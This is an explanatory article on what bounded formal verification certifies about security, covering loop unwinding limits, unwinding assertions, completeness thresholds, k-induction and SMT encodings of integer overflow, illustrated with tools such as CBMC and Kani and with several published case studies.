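# What bounded formal verification does and does not certify about security

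## What a verification result says and how to read one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a piece of hardware has a stated property, such as never reading memory outside its own buffers. The proof concerns a mathematical description of the program, and a computer usually does or checks the reasoning. Engineers first used such proofs where a failure could kill people or end a mission. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software in medical devices, dates the earliest safety cases built on proof to around 1990. Its examples include the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro and NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where formal analysis found five timing faults before launch.

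Formal verification is useful for security because a proof can cover the inputs nobody has tried, which are the ones attackers look for. It used to be rare because it was expensive. That has changed now that language models write proofs, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Much verification is bounded, meaning that it covers loops only up to a set number of iterations, or inputs only up to a set size. So although a great deal of software is now called "verified", the results differ widely in strength.

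### Testing and proving one short function

Firecracker, the open-source program with which Amazon runs small virtual machines, contains a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by Euclid's method. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, use it to introduce their checker for programs in the language Rust. In outline:

```
gcd(x, y):
    (a, b) = (x, y)
    while b is not 0:
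        (a, b) = (b, a mod b)
    return a
```

Given 12 and 18, the pair (a, b) goes from (12, 18) to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the function returns 6. This test shows that the function is right for one pair. Each input is a 64-bit number, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take some 10²² years. Fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, covers far more pairs but still only a sample. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that fuzzing also gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state that it did not reach during fuzzing. They put the chance of meeting this condition at close to zero for any non-trivial program, though on intuition alone.

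A proof replaces the numbers with unknowns. Delmas and colleagues write a harness, a small program in which x and y stand for any 64-bit values. The harness assumes that both are positive, calls the function, and asserts that the result is not zero and divides both inputs. The verifier discards every run in which an "assume" condition is false and treats every run in which an "assert" condition is false as an error.

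Kani then turns the code and the assertions into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas over integers, bit strings, arrays and the like. Program assignments need a little rewriting first. As Lourenço, Frade and Pinto, in *A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form*, explain, the instruction x := x + 1 cannot become the equation x = x + 1, which has no solution, so tools number the successive values and write x₂ = x₁ + 1. If $E_k$ stands for all the equations of the program with its loops written out $k$ times, and $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$ are the checks, the solver receives

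$$E_k \wedge (\neg\varphi_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg\varphi_m).$$

The formula describes a run in which at least one check fails. If it is satisfiable, the solver's values are a concrete counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, no run that the formula covers breaks any check. A solver can also run out of time, which doesn't show whether any check can fail. This happened when Delmas and colleagues set the bound to 94 for the loop, which needs at most 93 rounds for 64-bit inputs, and the check did not finish within an hour.

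They got an answer by using a loop invariant instead, which is a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every round. For Euclid's method, the useful invariant is that a and b have the same common divisors as x and y. A number divides both a and b exactly when it divides both b and a mod b, so each round preserves the invariant, and by induction it holds after any number of rounds. When b reaches 0, the common divisors of a and b are the divisors of a, the largest of which is a itself. With this invariant, the tool's 202 checks all passed in 0.54 seconds.

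However, the attempt that gave an answer checked a less interesting property than the one that gave none. The invariant implies that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not take that last step automatically, so Delmas and colleagues settled for the weaker property that the result is greater than zero. A function that always returns 1 would also satisfy this property.

### The terms

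Murray and van Oorschot define a proof as a mechanised, logically sound deductive argument about a formal model of a system. The **model** is the mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. In the example, it is Kani's translation of the Rust compiler's intermediate code, with fixed rules for how arithmetic and memory behave. The **specification** is the formal statement of what the program must do or must never do, and a **property** is one such requirement. A specification often has a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the program must then satisfy. Logicians write this as {φ} C {ψ}, where φ is the precondition, C is the program and ψ is the postcondition. Lourenço and colleagues use the common "partial" reading, in which the postcondition must hold only if the program stops, so a program that loops forever meets every postcondition.

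An **assumption** is a condition that the proof takes for granted. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish conditions that whoever installs the system can arrange, such as keeping a feature switched off, from expectations about what an attacker can do and from hypotheses about the world, such as that hardware behaves as specified. An administrator can check a setting, but it is harder to check that no attacker has a capability the model left out.

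The **trusted base** is everything that must be correct but that the proof does not check: the translation from code to model, the solver or proof checker, and the compiler that produces the running program. Papers differ on what counts as an assumption and what belongs to the trusted base, and many list the two together. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls the trusted base the main threat to the validity of a verification result, and holds that every proof about a real artefact has one. The proof itself can usually be left out of the trusted base. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, since a small checker rejects the invalid ones. This argument holds for the proof but not for the theorem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proof systems, counts the theorem's wording as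 part of the trusted base, because a checker will accept a sound proof of a misstated or empty theorem.

**Refinement** is a proof that everything a more concrete description of a program can do is allowed by a more abstract description of the same program, so a guarantee about the abstract description also holds for the concrete one. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) reports a small practical case. One of the tools needed minor edits to the source code before it could verify a linked list, so a refinement checker established that every behaviour of the original code was also a behaviour of the edited version.

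### Four kinds of result behind one word

Verification methods differ most visibly in what they quantify over, that is, in what the "all" in "all executions" ranges over.

| Method | What the result ranges over | What people usually mean by "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Every input that the harness admits, along every execution up to the bound | The tool found no failed check within the bound |
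| SMT query on a code fragment | Every value of the variables in the formula for that fragment | The solver answered "unsatisfiable" |
| Unbounded deductive proof | Every input that meets the precondition, for any number of loop rounds | The code meets its written contract |
| Machine-checked proof of a whole system | Every execution of a model of the complete program, often with modelled surroundings | A proof checker accepted a theorem about the whole program |

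Pearce (2021) gives a small example of bounded verification, a function that looks up an item's position in an array. The proof covers a search for 0 in an array of any two non-zero numbers, and Pearce then extends the approach to arrays of up to three elements. The tool could not handle arrays of arbitrary size. Within these bounds the proof is much stronger than a test, but it provides evidence about four-element arrays only by analogy.

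A query can be smaller still and cover only a fragment of a function. For example, one could ask a solver for 64-bit values a and b where b is not zero and a mod b is at least as large as b. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that every round of Euclid's loop makes b smaller. A claim about the whole function still requires someone to supply the argument about the loop. Similarly, when engineers verify selected functions in a larger program, the result depends on unproved assumptions about the surrounding code. *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (2025) verifies parts of an experimental operating system this way, and acknowledges that it assumes the unverified code in each module does not break what the verified code established.

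Deductive proof removes the bound but takes human effort, mostly to find invariants. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such annotations as a barrier for developers who have never studied formal logic. Whole-system proofs, such as those for the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, have historically required the most effort.

The table is ordered only by range, not by the value of the evidence. For example, an unbounded proof that a result is positive may be less useful to a user than a bounded proof that it is correct.

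Even results from a single verification method can differ in what they establish. Cook and colleagues automatically generated 16,748 harnesses for Rust's standard library, and 11,970 passed, but they warn that these passes are not equally strong evidence. Even with hand-written harnesses included, only 989 functions passed against a formal contract. Another 622 functions, which Rust labels unsafe, passed without a contract. Either those functions are safe in the respects Kani checks, or the checks miss what makes them unsafe, and a human reviewer or another tool has to determine which. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and speaking instead of verifying certain properties of a certain thing. Keles also notes that a test that finds a bug supports a claim that something exists, which anyone can check by inspecting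 the bug report, while a proof supports a claim about all cases, which a mistake in any definition can invalidate.

### The five parts of a complete statement

A complete verification result can be stated in one sentence: *property P holds of model M, for inputs and steps within bound B, under assumptions A, relying on trusted base T.* For the divisor function, P is that the result is positive and no built-in check fails. M is Kani's translation of the code. B is 64-bit inputs, with no limit on loop iterations. A is that both inputs are positive, and T includes Kani, its underlying model checker, and the SMT solver.

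Leave out any part and a true statement can become a false one.

- **Property.** Replace the function's body with a line that returns 1. The result is still provably positive, but "verified to compute the greatest common divisor" is now false.
- **Model.** Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, construct a small library whose harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The program provably never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. Yet the read function compares each request with the stream's total length when it should use what remains, so a client that twice reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream overruns the end by 16. "This harness never crashes" is true, and "this library never crashes" is false.
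- **Bound.** Euclid's loop ends within 93 rounds for 64-bit inputs. For 128-bit inputs it can take nearly twice as many.
- **Assumptions.** If both inputs are zero, the function returns zero, and the claim that its result is always positive fails.
- **Trusted base.** In April 2026 kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described fuzzing a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its main theorems states that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under one gigabyte. Over 105 million runs turned up no memory fault in the verified code. They did turn up a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which the proofs take for granted. "The algorithm is correct" survived; "the running program has no memory faults" did not.

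Some recent papers come close to stating all five. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions and a correspondence to the deployed system. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which has AI agents build verified checkers, defines "certified" to mean that a property holds for the input as a trusted parser reads it, relative to a specification the agents may not alter and under only the assumptions in a published list. It also concedes that a wrong specification can be frozen as easily as a right one. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) leaves human reviewers to judge, after the checker has accepted the proofs, whether the specification is right, whether the proved properties are the right ones for the code, and what the results take on trust. It explicitly excludes leakage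 through side channels such as timing from its claims.

### "Up to modeling assumptions"

The standard caveat for security proofs comes from a November 2015 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) states that formal methods can prove a system "secure against *all* possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)" by modelling both the system and the adversary. The report adds that formal methods can exclude only gaps that their models can express.

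Murray and van Oorschot read the parenthesis as restricting "all possible attacks" to attacks that fit the model, and "secure" to a real system that behaves as the model does. They suspect that non-experts miss these restrictions. In their two-line example, a program checks that an index lies within an array before reading the array at that index. In a simple model of the processor's cache, one can prove that this code affects only the cache areas that its own variables can occupy. Many modern processors start the read before the check has finished and so disturb other areas as well, which is the basis of the Spectre attacks published in 2018. The proof about the model remains valid, but these processors do not behave as the model assumes.

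The proof is still useful despite these limits. Murray and van Oorschot quote Herley and van Oorschot's earlier point that a formal guarantee "concentrates" the remaining doubt on the assumptions, so a reviewer can examine those instead of thousands of lines of code. That review can easily take longer than expected. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) observes that even an assumption stated in full can be hard to check against the deployed system, and that the damage if it fails can be hard to assess. The theorem itself also takes time to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it in two lectures.

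## Checking the bound: loop limits, input limits and when a bounded check is a full proof

The bound is usually the easiest part of a verification result to find, because it is a number in a script or harness, but it is also easy to misread. A check limited to 20 loop iterations can be a proof about every execution of one program and miss nearly every execution of another, so the bound alone isn't enough to determine how much a result covers.

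### From a loop to a formula

The following C fragment should clear a 16-byte buffer:

```
char buf[16];
for (int i = 0; i <= 16; i++)
    buf[i] = 0;
```

The condition should be `i < 16`. As written, the loop runs 17 times, and the last iteration writes to `buf[16]`, one byte past the end. Bounded model checking looks for this kind of fault in four steps.

1. Copy the loop body k times. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, which documents the widely used C Bounded Model Checker (CBMC), puts each copy inside an "if" that tests the loop condition. A run that leaves the loop early skips the remaining copies, and the resulting program has no loops.
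2. Turn that program into equations with numbered variables, as for the divisor function: i₀ = 0, i₁ = i₀ + 1, i₂ = i₁ + 1 and so on.
3. Negate the property. The property is that every write lands between positions 0 and 15. Its negation is that at least one copy runs with an index outside that range.
4. Ask a solver whether the equations and the negated property can be true together.

With ten copies, the indices run from 0 to 9, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With twenty copies, it finds a solution in which the seventeenth copy writes to position 16.

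CBMC, which is also the engine inside Kani, works on programs directly in this way. The classical form of the method works on a transition system, which consists of a set of states and a rule for moving between them. A state is a snapshot of every variable. As *Synthesizing Update Schedules with Game-Based Extension of Bounded Model Checking* (2026) describes it, the checker unrolls the rule up to a fixed bound and asks whether a run of at most that length has the behaviour in question. When that behaviour is a violation of a property P, the formula is

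$$I(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg P(s_i).$$

The term $I(s_0)$ requires the run to start in a permitted initial state. Each $T(s_i, s_{i+1})$ requires the system to be able to move from one state to the next in a single step, so together these terms describe a run of k steps. (A system that has stopped counts as staying in its last state.) The final group requires P to be false in at least one of the k + 1 states. A solution is therefore a run that violates P, with a value for every variable at every step. If there is no solution, P holds for the first k steps of every run, but the formula does not cover step k + 1.

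### Counterexample, bounded result or full proof

To find out whether k was large enough, the checker can assert after the last copy of the loop body that the loop condition is now false. This check is called the unwinding assertion. In the buffer example with ten copies, it asserts that i₁₀ is greater than 16. Since i₁₀ is 10, it fails.

Samanta, in *Bounded Model Checking*, a set of university lecture slides, separates the unwinding assertion from the property, which gives three possible outcomes:

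- The property fails. The solver's values describe a run that breaks it, and a larger bound would not make that run go away.
- The property passes and the unwinding assertion fails. No run breaks the property within k passes, but at least one run continues beyond them.
- Both pass. No run is longer than the bound, so the bounded check has covered everything that the model can do.

In the last case, a bounded check is a full proof. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) describes the guarantee as "unconditional for that program". Its example is the loops in ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. Those loops always process exactly 256 coefficients.

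A checker can instead *assume* that the loop has finished after the last copy. The verifier then discards every run that needs another pass, as it would any run that breaks an assumption. It can still find violations in runs that finish within the limit, but it reports "success" for both a bounded result and a full proof, so the user can't tell which one they have.

The documented behaviour of CBMC gives these results for the buffer loop and for a repaired version with the condition `i < 16`:

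| Loop | Limit | With unwinding assertions | With unwinding assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, 17 passes | 10 | Unwinding assertion fails; no overflow found | Success |
| Faulty, 17 passes | 20 | Overflow found | Overflow found |
| Repaired, 16 passes | 10 | Unwinding assertion fails; no overflow found | Success |
| Repaired, 16 passes | 20 | Success, for every execution | Success |

With assumptions and a limit of 10, the check gives the same output for the faulty program and the repaired one. *Loop unwinding*, a CBMC tutorial, shows a similar pair of results for a program that does not fix the length of its array. With a limit of 11, CBMC reports success without unwinding assertions and an unwinding failure with them.

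CBMC's loop limit is also easy to set wrongly, because it counts how often the program tests the loop condition. That is one more than the number of passes, since the last test ends the loop. The repaired loop makes 16 passes, so it needs a limit of 17. With a limit of 16, the unwinding assertion fails even though the program is correct, which is inconvenient but harmless. *What is loop unwinding?*, another page of CBMC's documentation, warns that the companion tool goto-instrument counts passes instead, so the same limit allows a different number of passes in each tool.

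That page also recommends always turning unwinding assertions on. According to Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc*, CBMC has turned them on by default since version 6.0, along with checks on array bounds, pointers and division by zero. The flag `--no-standard-checks` turns all of these off, `--no-unwinding-assertions` turns off only the unwinding assertions, and CBMC cannot combine unwinding assertions with its coverage mode. The CProver manual, in a version last modified in February 2026, still describes unwinding assertions as an option to switch on. If a log doesn't mention them, they may have been on or off, so a reviewer needs the version number and the exact command.

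### A limit of 1,300 that found nothing

If every run needs more passes through a loop than the limit allows, an unwinding assumption makes the verifier discard every run at the limit, so it never examines the loop's later passes or the code after the loop.

This happened in a 2014 case study at KAIST, a South Korean university. Kim and Kim, in *SAT-based Bounded Software Model Checking for Embedded Software*, applied CBMC to the file-listing command `ls` from BusyBox, a collection of small utilities for embedded devices. They wrote 15 assertions based on the command's published standard and turned unwinding assertions off to save memory. When they gave every loop the same limit of 1,300, CBMC found no bugs. A loop near the start of the program needed 1,320 passes to clear an array, so none of the runs CBMC examined got past that loop.

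Working out the smallest number of passes needed to leave each of the program's 53 loops took a graduate student three days. Forty loops needed one pass or none. With each limit set one above its minimum, CBMC found two bugs. With each limit set two above, it found two more, but run time rose from about six minutes to three hours, and memory use from 4.3 to 15.5 gigabytes. Raising the limits by one more exhausted the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory. The bugs were minor, such as a missing space between columns, and both hardware and CBMC have improved since. But the study shows why a large uniform limit is weak evidence, since the limit of 1,300 was far more than most loops needed and still too small for one that mattered.

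### Limits on the input

A harness can limit the input, so a check may still be bounded even with unwinding assertions turned on. For loops over a buffer of unknown length, *What is loop unwinding?* recommends having the harness assume that the length is less than 100 and setting the loop limit to 100. The unwinding assertion then passes because no buffer that the harness allows can make the loop exceed that limit.

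The result is a full proof for buffers of up to 99 bytes, but it doesn't cover a buffer of 100 bytes. No check fails to show this gap, because the bound is now set in an assumption instead of on the tool's command line. "All unwinding assertions passed" means that the loop limit was high enough *for the inputs the harness allows*, so a reviewer who checks only the loop limits will miss the limit on buffer size.

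Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) argue in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* that no formal guarantee supports a common defence of small input limits, which is that bugs tend to show up on small inputs. They warn that bounded proofs therefore "can easily convey a false sense of correctness". They also show that for some programs this intuition about small inputs can be proved.

### Completeness thresholds

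A completeness threshold is a bound large enough that, if no counterexample of that length or less exists, the property holds without any bound. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues state in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that a threshold exists for every finite model and every property in a standard temporal logic. For a property such as "this bad state never occurs", it is enough to search for as many steps as the shortest route to the most distant reachable state takes. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell explain in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking* that researchers usually express thresholds in terms of such features of the model, for example its diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between states.

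The threshold can be far too large to use. Suppose a 32-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 1 at every step, and the property to check is that it never reaches its maximum value. The property is false, but the shortest counterexample is 4,294,967,295 steps long. A formula covering that many steps needs about 137 billion true-or-false variables for the counter alone, roughly 8,000 times as many as the largest formula that CBMC solved in the BusyBox study. A running program that adds 1 every microsecond reaches the maximum in 72 minutes. So a real system, or an attacker prepared to wait, can reach a failure that is too many steps away for a bounded checker to find.

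Programs that accept arrays of any size have infinitely many states, so the classical definition doesn't help. Reinhard and colleagues instead define a threshold as a set of input values: if the program meets its specification for every value in the set, it meets it for all values. Their example program sorts an array and then reads one fixed position. The loop compares neighbouring elements, a[i] and a[i+1], and can cause a memory error only if the array is large enough for the loop to run. The final read can cause one only if the array is too short to contain that position. Checking a set of sizes that includes both cases, wherever they are possible, therefore misses no memory error.

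For one choice of the program's constants, the sorting code runs only on arrays with at least two elements, and the final read is of the first element, so that read can never fail. The threshold is then the single size two, so proving memory safety for arrays of exactly two elements proves it for arrays of every size. Pearce's proof for arrays of up to three elements included no argument that the result extends to larger arrays.

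However, the argument covers only memory safety, not whether the program sorts correctly. It also removes the bound on only one quantity. If the program also processes a list, the result still holds only for lists up to the length checked. Reinhard and colleagues suggest using the time saved on the array to check longer lists.

### k-induction

The other way to remove the bound is induction. Instead of searching every step that the system can take, the checker proves that a run which has behaved well for k steps must also behave well at the next. The *base case* is an ordinary bounded check, which shows that nothing goes wrong in the first k steps. The *inductive step* asks the solver about

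$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} \big(P(s_i) \wedge T(s_i, s_{i+1})\big) \wedge \neg P(s_k).$$

This describes k good states in a row followed by a bad one. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such sequence can occur, and together with the base case this proves P for runs of any length. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) describes an algorithm that increases k by one each time and also checks at each value, as an unwinding assertion would, whether the loop has already unrolled completely.

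Because the formula leaves out the term for the initial state, the k good states can come from any point in a run, which makes the result unbounded. But those states may also be unreachable, so the step can fail even when the property is true.

Suppose the 32-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and wraps around to 0 when it passes its maximum. It holds only even numbers, so the property "the counter is never 7" is true. Induction with k = 1 still fails, because the solver returns a counterexample in which the counter holds 5, which satisfies the property, and then moves to 7. With k = 2 the counterexample is 3, 5, 7. Larger values of k only lengthen this chain of odd numbers, and the induction step doesn't succeed until k exceeds two billion.

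The remedy is to prove a stronger property, that the counter is even. This holds at the start, and adding 2 preserves it, so induction proves it with k = 1. Once the checker can use this fact, it rules out 5 as a starting point, and the original property follows. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the bounded model checker of that name, such auxiliary invariants are the standard remedy for a failed step. ESBMC can also take candidate invariants from a language model. It checks each one with a solver before relying on it, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make the result incorrect.

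The loop invariant that let the greatest-common-divisor proof succeed was also an inductive argument. Delmas and colleagues report that Kani checks it by running the loop body exactly twice in a single query, whatever the size of the input. However, a failed inductive step doesn't show whether the property is false or the invariant is too weak.

### How bounds behave in practice

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on what small bounds miss. The researchers put 89 published memory-safety defects back into the code of four embedded operating systems and wrote 73 "unit proofs", CBMC harnesses that each cover one function and the code around it. The proof writers knew which functions had contained defects but not what the defects were. They set every loop limit to 1 at first and raised it only when a coverage report showed that some lines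 of code had not run.

The proofs exposed 66 of the 89 defects, or 74%. Another 8, or 9%, appeared only after the researchers increased the "BMC bounds", a term they use to include the number of source files checked. Exposing three of the 8 required an extra file, four required more loop passes and one required longer strings, so limits on loop passes and input length hid five defects, just under 6% of the total. The remaining 15 stayed hidden, ten of them because CBMC ran out of memory.

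Most of the five defects involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The first pass of a copying loop runs every line inside it, so the coverage report looked complete well before the loop had made enough passes to overflow the buffer. One defect needed a string length of 32, but the default was 20. The study's criteria for a finished proof were that the run ended, that it covered all reachable lines, and that every reported violation had an explanation, but they did not include complete loop unwinding.

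The 74% is encouraging for anyone looking for bugs, as are the 19 new defects the study found, but it is less reassuring as evidence that a component has none. The sample consists of defects that were already published, and the proof writers knew that each function had once been faulty, which may have made them more persistent. The missed defects also tended to involve copying outside data into a fixed buffer, which is one of the oldest routes for an attack.

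*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, tried to set loop limits high enough to expose memory errors. For each loop that the checker has not fully unwound, a language model uses the buffer size and how far each pass advances to estimate how many passes would make a nearby memory access invalid. For a 16-byte buffer, the estimate is seventeen writes, whatever the coverage report shows. The system exposed 40 of 60 recreated vulnerabilities when it checked one source file at a time and 39 when it included adjacent files. Too little unwinding caused only one miss in the first setting and three in the second.

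These limits are still estimates, and a wrong one leaves the proof bounded without making it fail. When a larger limit would exceed the time or memory budget, AutoSOUP reports that limit without applying it, so a reviewer can follow up. A generous uniform limit performed worse. An older tool in the same comparison gave every loop a limit of 20 and ran out of time on 23 of 57 targets, partly because of that limit.

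Ordinary projects also use small limits. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 verification set-ups from 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani. Explicit loop limits appeared in 54% of the set-ups. The largest limit in each of those set-ups had a median of two, although one reached 1,515. Only three projects wrote any loop invariants.

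By CBMC's count, the median limit of two is enough only for a loop that makes at most one pass. But all 24 projects had unwinding assertions on, and only two of the 1,948 set-ups that ran to completion failed them. For nearly all the others, the limits were therefore sufficient for the inputs that the harnesses admitted. The counts of loop limits don't show how small the harnesses kept those inputs, which is the more important question about these projects. Kolyakov and colleagues leave open whether the choices suit the properties or mostly reflect a wish to save computing time.

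### Questions to ask about a stated bound

A "bound of 100" is not usable without a unit, because the number could count passes through a loop, tests of the loop condition, bytes of input, elements in a list or levels of recursion. CBMC also has a depth option that counts instructions along a path in its internal version of the program.

A bounded result holds only up to its bound unless something shows that the bound was sufficient. For a loop limit, unwinding assertions show this if they were enabled and passed. For an input limit, it takes an argument that larger inputs cannot introduce new violations, such as a completeness threshold or an inductive proof.

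A reviewer should ask who chose the bound and why. A limit of 17 for a loop over a 16-byte buffer follows from the code, and anyone can verify it. Other limits come from a tool's default, the machine's memory, a coverage report or a language model's estimate. These can be reasonable, but they reflect what was convenient to check, so the reviewer should also ask what happened when somebody tried a larger value. If that check ran out of time, the result should include the timeout. The bound should also be reviewed whenever the code changes. The divisor function's limit, for example, would need review if its inputs grew beyond 64 bits.

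The effect of a bound on security depends on whether an attacker can control the quantity it limits. An ML-KEM loop processes 256 coefficients whatever a hostile sender does, so a limit that covers all of them does not weaken the security claim. The length of a network message or a file name is different, because the sender chooses it. If a proof covers names of up to 20 characters and the program accepts longer ones, an attacker can send a name of 21 characters. The bound is harmless only if the running program rejects anything larger before it reaches the verified code. The security argument then depends on that rejection, so somebody has to check it too. The same applies to generous limits, such as the 64 MiB input limit in Anthropic's library proofs.

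## Checking the encoding: what a solver's answer says about real code

A solver checks a formula that a person or tool has produced from the code. Even when the bound covers every execution, an "unsatisfiable" result applies to the program only as far as the formula describes it. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the translation kept, simplified or left out.

### From C code to equations

Sinz (2009), in *Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, translates a short C function by hand. The function rounds a number up to the next power of two. In outline:

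```
round_up(x):
    subtract 1 from x
    for s = 1, 2, 4, ... below the number of bits in x:
        x = x OR (x shifted right by s places)
    return x + 1
```

The shift moves the binary digits of x to the right, and OR gives a 1 wherever either of two numbers has a 1. Each pass copies the leading 1 further to the right, until every digit below it is also 1. Adding 1 then gives a power of two. For x = 5000, the function subtracts 1 to get 4999, fills in the digits to get 8191, and returns 8192.

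Sinz's harness assumes that x is greater than 4096 and at most 8192, and asserts that the result is 8192. With 32-bit integers, the loop makes five passes. With the loop unrolled and the successive values of x numbered, the formula consists of these conditions, where ≫ is the shift to the right and | is OR:

$$4096 < x_0 \le 8192, \qquad x_1 = x_0 - 1$$

$$x_{k+1} = x_k \mathbin{|} (x_k \gg 2^{k-1}) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 5$$

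$$r = x_6 + 1, \qquad r \neq 8192$$

Each variable is a string of 32 bits, and each operation behaves as it does on the processor. No values satisfy all the conditions, so the assertion holds for all 4,096 inputs the harness allows.

The choice of arithmetic makes no difference for these inputs, but it does for x = 2³⁰ + 1. The right answer is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. If the formula uses 32-bit addition, the result wraps around to −2³¹ and an assertion that it equals 2³¹ fails, whereas with unlimited integers the assertion passes. Under the C standard, signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. A tool that follows the standard needs a separate overflow check because the equations do not contain one.

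### Over-approximation and under-approximation

An encoding *over-approximates* a program if it allows all of the program's executions and possibly others. A clean result is then sound, because any violation in the program would also appear in the encoding. An alarm may be false, because the counterexample may be an execution that the program can't perform. An encoding *under-approximates* a program if it allows some, but not all, of the program's executions and no others. Every alarm is then real, but a clean result doesn't rule out violations in the missing executions.

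Loop invariants usually over-approximate a loop's behavior. In the standard encoding, as Lourenço and colleagues describe it, the tool gives arbitrary values to the variables the loop changes (a step called "havoc"), assumes the invariant for those values, and runs the loop body once. As in k-induction, the starting values can include states the loop never reaches, so a weak invariant causes false alarms. Unrolling a loop a few times and assuming it has finished under-approximates its behavior.

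Specialists use the word "sound" in opposite senses. Lourenço and colleagues call a checker sound if it finds every violation and complete if it raises no false alarms. Sinz calls it sound if every error it reports is real and complete if it misses none. A tool advertised as "sound" may therefore offer either guarantee. Here, a clean result is sound if it rules out real violations.

Many common simplifications add some executions and remove others:

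| Simplification | What it adds | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant and arbitrary values in place of a loop | States that the loop never reaches | Nothing |
| Arbitrary return value in place of a function | Values that the function never returns | Changes that the function makes elsewhere |
| Unlimited integers | Numbers too large for the machine | Overflow and wrap-around |
| A single thread | Nothing | Interference from other threads, interrupts and devices |
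| Allocation that always succeeds | Nothing | Runs in which memory is exhausted |
| Harness precondition | Nothing | Every input that breaks the precondition |

### Machine integers and unlimited integers

Lourenço and colleagues illustrate loop encodings with a program that computes n! by multiplying f by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its invariant says that f equals (i − 1)!, where i is the next factor. Over unlimited integers, the program is correct for every n. With an unsigned 32-bit variable, it is correct only up to n = 12, because 13! is 6,227,020,800 and the machine would store 1,932,053,504. Lourenço and colleagues leave the number type open on purpose, since their subject is the translation of loops, but a claim about deployed code has to specify it.

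Overflow matters most for security when a program calculates how much memory it needs. Suppose a program reads a count n from a file and reserves n × 16 bytes, calculating the size in 32 bits. A solver checking whether the true product can exceed 2³² − 1 returns "satisfiable", and the smallest such n is 2²⁸. The true product is then 2³², whose lowest 32 bits are all zero, so the program requests zero bytes to hold about 268 million records.

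Now add the condition that n is at most 2²⁸ − 1. The largest possible product is

$$(2^{28} - 1) \times 16 = 2^{32} - 16,$$

which fits, and the query becomes unsatisfiable. This certifies the multiplication for every n up to the limit. It doesn't certify that any caller enforces the limit. If the code that reads the file passes on whatever count it finds, the program still has the fault and the proof is still valid. To close the gap, someone has to turn the assumption into an assertion at every call and verify that too. The limit is also specific to this expression. If the real code reserves another 16 bytes for a header, the total at n = 2²⁸ − 1 is exactly 2³², and the size wraps to zero again.

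The vendor of a scanner built on the Z3 solver published these two queries in April 2026 to show what such analysis can find and rule out. The vendor acknowledges that its encodings are reduced patterns. These encodings describe the arithmetic of a suspected fault and can leave out guards elsewhere in the program, the compiler's behaviour and the effects of other functions. A "satisfiable" result therefore gives an engineer a possible fault to investigate, while an "unsatisfiable" result rules out the fault in the encoded pattern but not necessarily in the program.

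Another of the vendor's queries concerns wolfSSL, a cryptography library whose maintainers had repaired a group of left shifts on signed numbers. The query for the code "after fix" tests whether a 32-bit value can exceed 2³² − 1. That is the largest number 32 binary digits can express, so the query is unsatisfiable for the repaired code, the faulty code and any other program, and it certifies nothing about the repair. The allocation query would fail in the same way if the formula calculated the product in 32 bits before comparing it with the limit. An easy test for an "after" query is to run it on the code from before the repair, where it should be satisfiable.

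The wolfSSL repair may still be correct. In C, left-shifting a signed number is undefined if the result doesn't fit the type. Left-shifting an unsigned number drops the bits that don't fit, and is defined as long as the shift distance is less than the number's width. A reviewer can confirm the change of type by reading the line, so a solver could be more useful for checking that no shift distance reaches 32 and that the new code always produces the intended bytes.

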